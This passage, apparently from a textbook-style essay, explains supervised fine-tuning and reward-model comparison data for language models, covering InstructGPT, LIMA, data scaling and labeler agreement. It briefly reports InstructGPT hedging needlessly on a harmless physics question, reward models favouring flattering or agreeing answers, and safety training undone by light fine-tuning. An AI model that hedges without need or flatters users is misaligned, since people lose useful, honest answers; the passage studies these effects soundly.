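The labelers followed written instructions, which the researchers revised during the project, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. They had to work out what the user wanted and skip a prompt if they couldn't tell. When they produced training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation of the models, OpenAI reversed that order.

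Labelers wrote most of the prompts as well as the answers. For "plain" prompts, they made up any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples. "User-based" prompts were based on the plans that applicants described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service. To protect the applicants' privacy, one labeler turned these descriptions into vague tasks, and others wrote prompts to match.

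The few-shot kind includes the earlier tweet example, where one instruction yields several demonstrations. Each has a long prompt full of labelled tweets and a one-word answer, but the monopsony example on Karpathy's slide has a short request and a full paragraph in reply.

Most of InstructGPT's demonstrations were closer in length to the tweets. The labelers' own prompts averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them averaged 38, while customers' prompts averaged 153 tokens and the answers to them averaged 88. By these averages, the answers in the whole collection, including the validation examples, total about 620,000 tokens, which is some 470,000 words, or roughly five novels.

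### Training on the answer

Before training, a program puts every demonstration into a fixed format called a chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, explains that special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the "system" (background instructions from the developer). The assistant's message ends with a special token, and the software stops generating text when the model produces that token. A base model hasn't been trained to stop once it has answered a question, so demonstrations also have to teach it when to finish.

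The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer. For an answer of A tokens,

loss = −(1/A) × [ln p(answer token 1 | prompt) + … + ln p(answer token A | prompt and earlier answer tokens)]

Suppose a

 request asks for the name of a French cheese, and the demonstrated answer is "Brie" followed by the stop token. If the model gives "Brie" a probability of 0.02 and the stop token 0.1, the loss is (3.91 + 2.30) / 2 ≈ 3.11. The model reads the request, but the loss doesn't include its predictions of the request's tokens. Researchers call this prompt masking. It matters most when prompts are long. In the demonstrations with labeler-written prompts, prompts make up 92% of the tokens, so a loss over every token would mostly train the model to predict prompts.

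For longer conversations, developers compute the loss on either all of the assistant's messages or only the last one. If the assistant uses tools such as a search engine, they also exclude the tools' output from the loss. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open post-training recipe, 61% of the tokens in the demonstrations count towards the loss.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss on the validation demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a sign to stop. But training for more epochs improved the answers' reward model scores and human ratings, so the researchers used reward model scores to choose which version to keep.

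The validation loss probably rises while the model's answers improve because the loss measures the probability the model assigns to one labeler's exact words. Most requests have many good answers. After several epochs, the model concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering and assigns a very low probability to a labeler's different but equally good wording.

The models that went on to reinforcement learning received a lighter version of this training, lasting two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. A test at the Chinese video company Bilibili suggests that such mixing involves a trade-off. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, fine-tuned a small model both without pretraining text and with it making up 40% of the tokens. Adding the pretraining text raised the overall score from 1.82 to 1.93 out of 3. Scores rose for open-ended questions and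 writing but fell for instruction following, knowledge and mathematics.

Repetition seems to help less when there are millions of demonstrations. Amazon trained for three epochs on its collection. The training loss dropped at the start of each new epoch, but scores on outside tests levelled off during the first epoch. The developers continued with a version saved after about 1.6 epochs.

### Model-written demonstrations

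Writing good answers is slow, and harder than judging them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven scholars of Islamic ethics, law and theology spent about a year producing 2,782 demonstrations and some comparisons. According to Lambert, human-written collections of only about 10,000 examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT's release, but large collections generated by models now work better on most tasks.

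The first step in generating demonstrations is to get prompts. In a method called self-instruct, a developer shows a model a few existing prompts and has it write another of the same kind. *ALMA* (2024) started from 5,000 prompts, showed the model three to five of them at random each time, and eventually collected 100 million different new ones. Common requests dominated the collection, so the researchers sorted the prompts into a million groups by similarity and took at most one prompt per group for each round of training.

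A capable model then answers the prompts. Developers often generate several answers to each prompt and keep only the best, a method called rejection sampling. On a maths problem with a known solution, a program can filter out the wrong answers. For other requests, a reward model can score the answers and select the highest-scoring one.

The answers can also come from an earlier version of the same model. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a base model with reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It then heavily filtered that model's reasoning to get more than 100,000 demonstrations for its reasoning model R1. Reinforcement learning therefore came before these demonstrations, whereas it comes after them in Karpathy's table.

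Li and colleagues filtered more than ten million pairs of instruction and answer down to fewer than 100,000. They grouped the pairs by similarity to keep the variety and scored them with a reward model. That total includes some pairs they added for types of instruction where the model was weak.

The filters also remove test questions, because a model that has seen them in training gets misleadingly high scores. For most tests, *Rufus-Air* took about 20 eight-word phrases from each question and dropped any demonstration that contained at least half of them. It used stricter checks for mathematics and science, including a search for text with a similar meaning, followed by manual review of the results. It removed 4,187 examples in total. Of these, 3,321 matched a single test of command-line work, all from one synthetic dataset.

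Amazon's team combined 17 public datasets instead of writing answers or paying people to write them. Many of the datasets contain answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. The demonstrations average about 3,000 answer tokens, compared with 43 in InstructGPT, largely because the data includes long mathematical reasoning and records of models using tools. It would be hard to hire people to write millions of examples like these.

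Model-written text may also be easier to learn from. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models under controlled conditions. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model, was a good predictor of how well the training worked, often better than the dataset's similarity to the test. Li and colleagues used comparisons to train their model to refuse unsafe requests. Human-written refusals were very improbable to the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on refusals that the model had written itself, after an instruction to refuse, did not have these effects.

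The drawbacks of using model-written answers are less well measured. An obvious risk is that the new model copies the mistakes and opinions of the model that wrote the answers. Sencar and colleagues worked on questions where this matters. Their experts put questions to three models at a time and kept only the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably by the standards of the Islamic tradition they aimed to represent. The experts then wrote better answers, or edited ones from a model or another source.

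The researchers added these 2,782 demonstrations to a collection of 2.94 million and trained one small model with them and one without. In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, three experts preferred the model with the added data in 51% of judgements and the other in 14%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. Adding about one example in a thousand clearly changed the model's behaviour on the chosen subjects. However, the experts had helped define the standard and had written the test questions, and they often disagreed about individual answers.

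Even these answers mix human and model writing. About 20% were a model's unedited output, and a language model corrected the grammar and style of the rest.

### LIMA and the case for few

In *LIMA* (May 2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the demonstrations from websites and wrote or edited the other 250 themselves. They chose highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and left out any written in the first person. For the wikiHow examples, they used an article's title as the prompt and its text as the answer, changing "This article" at the start to "The following answer".

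The last column below multiplies the number of examples by their average length.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) | All answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 527 | 210,600 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 362,200 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 | 41,100 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 66,800 |
| Natural Instructions, a public task collection | 50 | 92 | 4,600 |
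| Total | 1,000 | 685 | 685,300 |

LIMA's 1,000 answers contain about 10% more tokens than the 14,378 in InstructGPT's collection, although LIMA is famous for how little data it used. More than half of LIMA's answer text comes from wikiHow.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

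Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written demonstrations. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, found that 44 met the request, and rated 25 of those excellent.

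"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also reports smaller experiments, in which a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples at a time and ChatGPT graded its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than the uniform "how to" prompts of wikiHow. Adding more examples without making the prompts more varied barely improved the grades.

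Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies in which SFT mainly changed the probabilities of stylistic words. It also cites evidence that teaching a model new facts during SFT makes it hallucinate more, which is a reason to write demonstrations about things the base model has already learned.

LIMA's 43% score against GPT-4 includes ties, and people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. The training data had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. The data also had no conversations longer than one exchange, and adding 30 longer ones greatly improved LIMA's replies in extended chats. A thousand examples can evidently set a general style, but the model does worse on tasks that few or none of them cover.

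### The case for many

Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account. A few thousand demonstrations can substantially change how a model chats and raise its scores on chat tests, but these gains often don't carry over to harder skills. Lambert also points out that base models can learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths problems and then do better on other reasoning tests, so it makes little sense to call the change superficial. Lambert suggests about a million prompts as a working figure for SFT, beyond which returns diminish quickly.

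*Rufus-Air* likewise describes SFT as "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". After SFT alone, on nine million examples, its model solved 91% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, while another company's finished assistant, built from the same base model, solved 84%. The Rufus-Air model also scored higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (58% against 34%), but lower on difficult science questions (68% against 74%).

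These results show that SFT on a large, varied collection can produce a strong model. Amazon did not try fewer than nine million examples, so the results don't establish that so many are needed. The model's test scores levelled off within the first epoch, so part of the collection would probably have done about as well on those tests.

Base models have also changed since LIMA. Many, including Olmo 3, are now pretrained partly on instructions and answers, so SFT is no longer their first training on demonstrations. Li and colleagues measured the effect by training two versions of their base model, adding instruction data late in pretraining to only one. That version averaged 65% on six general tests and scored 28% on school maths problems, compared with 51% and 13% for the other. Success with a small SFT dataset may therefore depend partly on demonstrations in the base model's pretraining data.

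### Experiments that vary the number

An early test at OpenAI showed that having many demonstrations doesn't make up for having the wrong kind. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language exercises into instructions. Labelers still rated the resulting models slightly below the SFT model trained on 12,725 demonstrations. In the FLAN run, the reward model's scores stopped improving after about 400,000 examples.

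Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the tasks. The public collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, used far fewer demonstrations. They fine-tuned a base model with a billion parameters on between 8 and 256 of them. Each contained a request for the sum of two numbers, one line of working and an answer, all in a fixed layout. In half of the experiments, the sums were wrong. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, the school maths test. The table shows the share of test problems that each model could solve in two attempts.

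| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.9% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.3% |
| Best result with correct sums | 69.8% |

The demonstrations with wrong sums probably taught the model to lay out its working and answer consistently, which reinforcement learning could then build on. They can't have taught it arithmetic. Without any demonstrations, the model's reasoning stayed badly formatted. In a larger set of experiments, the team put realistic errors into the GSM8K solutions. When every solution had errors, accuracy straight after SFT averaged 14%, compared with 44% for correct solutions. After reinforcement learning, both reached about 60%.

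This is good evidence that a few examples can be enough to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, at least on problems with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence about assistants in general, because Misra and colleagues used one small model and one kind of problem, and no program can check advice or a poem in this way. The eight-point gap between the results for eight correct sums and eight wrong ones also suggests that results vary considerably by chance when the dataset is so small.

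Other results suggest that larger numbers of demonstrations help. Raghavendra and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's performance on many tasks keeps improving as demonstrations are added, well beyond the first few. They concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis was at best incomplete.

### Measuring how much a base model lacks

Part of the disagreement is about words. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and Amazon's developers describe SFT as drawing out abilities in one place and building them in another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it:

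C(task, score) = length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score

C(task, score | model) = the same, if the program can use the model's parameters for free

The hypothesis then becomes that, for many useful tasks, a program must be very long without a pretrained language model but can be short with one. A program that solves school maths problems without a model, for example, would have to contain both English and arithmetic, whereas a program that can use a pretrained model only has to contain what the model lacks.

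Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, but it can be no longer than any program that works. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. Some contain a prompt with instructions and examples. Others contain demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The longest contain extra parameters that the researchers trained beforehand.

They shortened the text in a program by compressing it with the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes up −log₂(p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Text to which the model gives a high probability therefore adds very little to the length.

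The researchers tested Olmo 3 in two sizes and a smaller model called SmolLM3. Without any help, the three base models solved between 3% and 30% of GSM8K problems. A program of about 545 bytes raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72%. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as long, raised it to 78%, and longer programs brought no substantial gain. For English-to-French translation, about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale. All three models needed slightly over a megabyte to reach their best scores on following precise instructions.

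These figures explain both sides' evidence. Zhou and colleagues were right that a base model can need very little information to perform well, and Raghavendra and colleagues were right that the last few points can take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of length against score, and deliberately don't set a length below which a change counts as superficial.

They also measured what complete post-training adds. The best score they could get from SmolLM3 on GSM8K rose from 58% for the base model to 83% for the finished assistant. The program length needed changed even more. The smaller Olmo 3 base model needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score, while for the post-trained models anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. However, the developers of both models had included training data for this test in post-training, which may account for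 some of the effect.

A program's length doesn't reflect the work of finding the program. For example, if a program contains extra parameters, its length doesn't include the demonstrations researchers used to train them. A developer may need thousands of demonstrations to find a change that takes only a few kilobytes to write down. The results therefore show how little needs to be added to a base model for these tasks, and only indirectly how many demonstrations a developer should collect.

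### Whether a small dataset changes a model lastingly

If demonstrations change so little, further training might easily undo them, as *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues. It describes language models as elastic in two senses. A pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and the further post-training has moved it, the faster it reverts when fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

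Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses several datasets at once. Take a large dataset, such as pretraining text, and a small one, such as demonstrations, then add a little new data that differs from both. The model now fits both of the original datasets less well, and

damage to small dataset ≈ constant × (size of large dataset / size of small dataset) × damage to large dataset

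"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares a model's pretraining and its later training on demonstrations to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, but it stretches the stiffer one much less. The size of each dataset corresponds to stiffness, and GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are about 480,000 times as many as the 620,000 tokens of answers used for InstructGPT. On this theory, new data that hardly affected the model's general command of language could wipe out what it had learned from the demonstrations.

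That number is only an illustration. The proof assumes the model fits all the datasets together, but in practice the demonstrations come after pretraining and the model may see them many times. It also assumes the datasets are unrelated, although the web contains many questions with good answers.

In experiments with models of several types and sizes, Ji and colleagues observed the predicted pattern. As they trained the models against their earlier post-training, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. The pattern also fits earlier findings that a little fine-tuning can make a safety-trained model unsafe, sometimes even when the new data is harmless.

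*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a later theory that also includes a force pulling a model back, and predicts that this force is stronger when the fine-tuning data is narrow. But the pull is not always towards pretrained behaviour. The paper cites experiments in which researchers deliberately made a safety-trained model harmful, then restored its safe behaviour very quickly. The model had learned that behaviour in post-training, from far less data than it saw in pretraining, and some effect of this smaller dataset had apparently survived even when the model's answers no longer showed it.

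## Comparisons between answers

A comparison only requires someone to choose between existing answers, while a demonstration requires them to write one. Developers use comparisons to train reward models, and sometimes to train the assistant directly.

### From answers to rankings to pairs

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so running it several times on one prompt produces different answers. In Karpathy's example, the SFT model writes three versions of a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards). Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labelers judged came from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

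The labelers first assessed each answer separately, rating its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst, with ties for answers of similar quality. The reward model was trained only on the rankings.

Each ranking covered between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains

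K(K − 1) / 2

pairs, because each answer forms a pair with K − 1 others, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice. If a labeler ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats three others, B beats two and C beats one, which makes six pairs. Nine answers give 36. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings because they are quicker to collect than single comparisons. A labeler reads nine answers to produce 36 pairs, but would have to read 72 if every pair consisted of new answers.

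The size of the dataset therefore depends heavily on whether one counts prompts or pairs of answers. OpenAI did not publish how many rankings had each length, so the table gives the totals for InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts if all the rankings were as short as possible and if all were as long as possible.

| Unit | If every ranking had four answers | If every ranking had nine answers |
|---|---|---|
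| Prompts, with one ranking each | 33,207 | 33,207 |
| Answers | 132,828 | 298,863 |
| Neighbouring pairs in the rankings | 99,621 | 265,656 |
| All pairs | 199,242 | 1,195,452 |

Many of the pairs are redundant. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the eight neighbouring pairs in a ranking of nine answers determine the other 28. The researchers also dropped ties, so the true number of pairs is a little lower than the table shows.

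Comparing datasets by their number of pairs alone can be misleading. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post at a time, so the 64,832 comparisons took 64,832 separate judgements. InstructGPT has at least three times as many pairs, but only about half as many separate rankings.

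Other developers let people say how much better one answer is. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint and so didn't allow ties. Anthropic still reduced each judgement to a choice between A and B before training the reward model.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

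The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives a score, r, at the last token. The rule that turns the difference between two scores into the odds of a preference is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Written as a probability, it is

probability that w beats l = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Here w is the answer that the labeler preferred and l is the other one. The loss for a pair is

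loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

The loss is the same −ln(p) as in pretraining, but the model predicts which of two answers won instead of which of tens of thousands of tokens comes next.

Suppose a reward model scores three palindrome functions, A, B and C, at 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The labeler ranks them A, C, B, perhaps because B fails on an empty string.

| Labeler's judgement | r_w − r_l | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
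|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than C | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A is better than B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| C is better than B | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Average | | | 0.58 |

A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to one minus the probability in the third column. That quantity is 0.73 for the pair the model got wrong and only 0.12 for the pair it was most confident about. After enough pairs like the last one, the model should learn to give lower scores to code that fails on unusual inputs.

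Adding 10 to every score would leave every loss unchanged, so a score means nothing by itself. After training, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, and warns against treating its score as an absolute measure of quality.

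The Bradley–Terry model also makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the score differences add up to 2.0, and the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. Developers still use the formula because it gives a simple loss, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses it to train its reward models.

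### Why OpenAI kept a prompt's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues first treated every pair of answers as a separate training example and shuffled the pairs. The reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training answers and getting worse at predicting new comparisons.

Scattering the pairs from each ranking through the training data made the reward model overfit, because each of the K ranked answers appears in K − 1 pairs. In a ranking of nine, the best answer wins eight comparisons, so the model adjusts its parameters for that answer on eight separate occasions, much as if it had gone through the data eight times. In OpenAI's experiments, training reward models for more than one pass quickly raised their loss on validation data, whereas SFT models had improved over 16 passes.

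The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. Training then adjusts the model's parameters once for the whole ranking, and a prompt with nine answers has no more weight than a prompt with four. The model also processes each answer only once, instead of once for every pair it appears in. Accuracy on new comparisons improved greatly.

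With this arrangement, the 33,207 prompts act more like 33,207 training examples than like a million. Each batch contained the rankings for 64 prompts, so a single pass through the data took about 520 adjustments to the model. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT models of every size because reward models with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable in training.

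### Whether judging is easier than writing

Karpathy said that researchers had no agreed explanation of why models trained with reinforcement learning beat SFT models, but suggested that it may be because judging answers is easier than writing them. A contractor might write a poor haiku about paperclips but could probably tell which of a few haikus is best. Comparisons would then let a developer use people's judgement even where their writing falls short. Lambert considers this one of the main reasons comparison data works so well, and thinks it applies to AI judges as well as to people.

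Earlier in the same talk, however, Karpathy had said that comparisons can be very difficult and that a single prompt can take people hours. The example on the slide was the palindrome function. A haiku takes seconds to read, and readers can reasonably judge it by their own taste. But code can look right and fail, and a confident medical answer can be wrong, so a careful judge has to run the code and look up the medical claims, which can take as long as writing an answer.

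Stiennon and colleagues report that the training data for their summary project took thousands of labeler hours. If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours, each of the 64,832 comparisons took roughly two to nine minutes, although the summaries were under 48 tokens long. Someone who had just read the post could probably write a summary of that length in a few minutes too, so judging summaries may not have been much faster than writing them.

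Training on comparisons produced better summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The model trained on comparisons outperformed the people whose writing it started from, as expected from the haiku argument. But those people were casual Reddit users. The fair test would have used an equally expensive set of careful demonstrations, which the researchers could not afford to collect.

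Judgements that are easy to make may also be less useful for training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this with annotators at the Chinese company Skywork AI, who labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. The table shows the average test score of a reward model after training on each set.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
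|---|---|---|
| No new comparisons (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a language model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also detailed rules, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain from unaided judgements could be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. Annotators in the last group had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI assistant run any code. The haiku argument therefore holds best for answers that people can assess at a glance. InstructGPT's labelers generally skipped prompts outside their expertise, so their comparisons probably contain relatively few hard cases.

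### How often labelers agree

When two of InstructGPT's labelers judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group of labelers, who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77.3%. In the summary project, even the researchers who had set the criteria agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so carelessness among labelers can't fully explain the disagreement.

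Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model learns more than the quirks of particular people. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the rankings of four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labelers they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training data, so most of what they had learned was evidently common to all the groups.

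The reward model, whose scores steer the assistant's training, has an accuracy of 72.4%. No model could predict every choice, because labelers disagree, and their agreement rate limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose labelers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two labelers would then agree about 72.5% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would be right only that often. Suppose instead that on every pair, each labeler has an 84% chance of making the more popular choice. The agreement rate would be about the same, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, but a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time.

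If labelers judge independently, the real limit lies somewhere between these cases. InstructGPT's reward model may already have reached it, or may have been as much as 11 points below it. Finding out would require several people to judge the same pairs, but to save money OpenAI had most pairs judged by only one labeler.

### Whose preferences the model learns

According to Ouyang and colleagues, the rankings, like the demonstrations, reflect the preferences of OpenAI's contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. OpenAI's customers also influenced the data by supplying most of the prompts. A customer's interests can differ from those of its users, for example if a company wants people to spend as much time as possible on its site. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees,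 which biased the group towards people in their networks. The labelers saw only the prompts and had to guess who would read an answer and why.

The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This suggests that the model suits other contractors from the same two companies, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

A single score also hides disagreement between labelers. If 60% of them like a joke in an answer and 40% find it irritating, the loss is lowest when the version with the joke scores 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Reinforcement learning then makes jokes more likely for everyone, including people who find them irritating. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving a minority group's judgements more weight when an answer particularly affects that group, or training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences.

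The instructions given to labelers can have side effects. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed several factors and possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT was overly cautious because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model learned this preference.

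Labelers also have preferences that their instructions don't mention. Lambert lists long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's opinions. A reward model can exaggerate these preferences. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small improvements to summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

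### How much more comparisons help

In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues also made an early measurement of how a reward model's accuracy depends on the amount of data. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. Eight times as many comparisons therefore added about 3.3 points, slightly less than making the model four times as large. At the same rate, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would add less than four points.

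Reward models also seem to need a minimum number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to produce as many comparisons as they liked. Reward models of all sizes did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data above that. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once brought no improvement, while four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. Pretraining text, by contrast, stays useful for about four passes.

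Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for a formula. They measured how much better an assistant's answers get when a reward model selects them, which is closer to what developers want than accuracy on pairs. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows as

gain ∝ √(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons, provided that training lets the assistant move far enough from its starting point to benefit. Ten times as much data then brings surprisingly little. Between 100,000 and a million comparisons, √(ln M) rises from 3.39 to 3.72, or by less than 10%.

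Comparisons help to pick the best of many answers, but the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, which limits how good the best one can be.

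In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, rather than people, judged up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. The smaller models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The formula fitted the results very well, and the pattern held when the researchers added random errors that reversed a third of the judgements. However, for the smallest model, a formula with plain ln M fitted almost equally well, and slightly better in the runs with errors. The experiments are convincing evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root.

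In the experiments, the number of prompts also grows with the number of comparisons. Each prompt had 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. InstructGPT may have about as many comparisons as the largest dataset, but they cover 33 times as many prompts. A developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on 30,000 prompts might well see a different curve.

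Two projects in 2025 used far more than a million comparisons. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Alibaba, used votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange instead of labelers. They paired replies to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as the winner, which gave about 15 million pairs. They then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

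With more data, all the models kept getting better at spotting answers that read well but contained planted errors or missed the point. On questions with a definite right answer, such as maths and programming problems, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did. No size of model clearly improved on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to their models giving less weight to style with more training, while the people and AI judges behind some of those tests favoured longer or richer answers.

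The source of the pairs also mattered. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange scored 84% on a standard test called RewardBench, compared with 77% and 69% for models trained on the same number from Reddit and Quora, respectively. A model trained only on pairs from the mathematics section of Stack Exchange did nearly as well, at 83%, even though the test also covers ordinary chat and safety.

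Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and found that quality mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their reward model. A model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the collection at that stage, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had nearly nine times as many parameters. Performance kept rising as they added more checked pairs. The final model was trained on 26 million checked pairs and averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model.

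Many of the rejected pairs had the wrong answer marked as the winner. When Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in some of these pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise reports that, in public datasets, an independent reward model fairly often gave a higher score to the answer labeled as the loser. This was less common for code, where a syntax error or missing feature makes the choice clearer.

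These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they might seem to. Stiennon and colleagues hired and trained labelers for one narrow task, so their data was fairly consistent and each doubling of it helped a little. A collection of public datasets mixes judgements made by different people and models under different rules, so another million pairs may contain as many contradictions as useful examples.

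Unlike web text, comparisons between an assistant's answers become less relevant as the assistant improves. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models makes its own kinds of mistakes. Developers therefore collect new comparisons as the model changes, as Meta did in 14 rounds for its Llama 2 models. The total number collected over many rounds may overstate how much useful data the final model had.

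### Comparisons by AI judges and automatic checks

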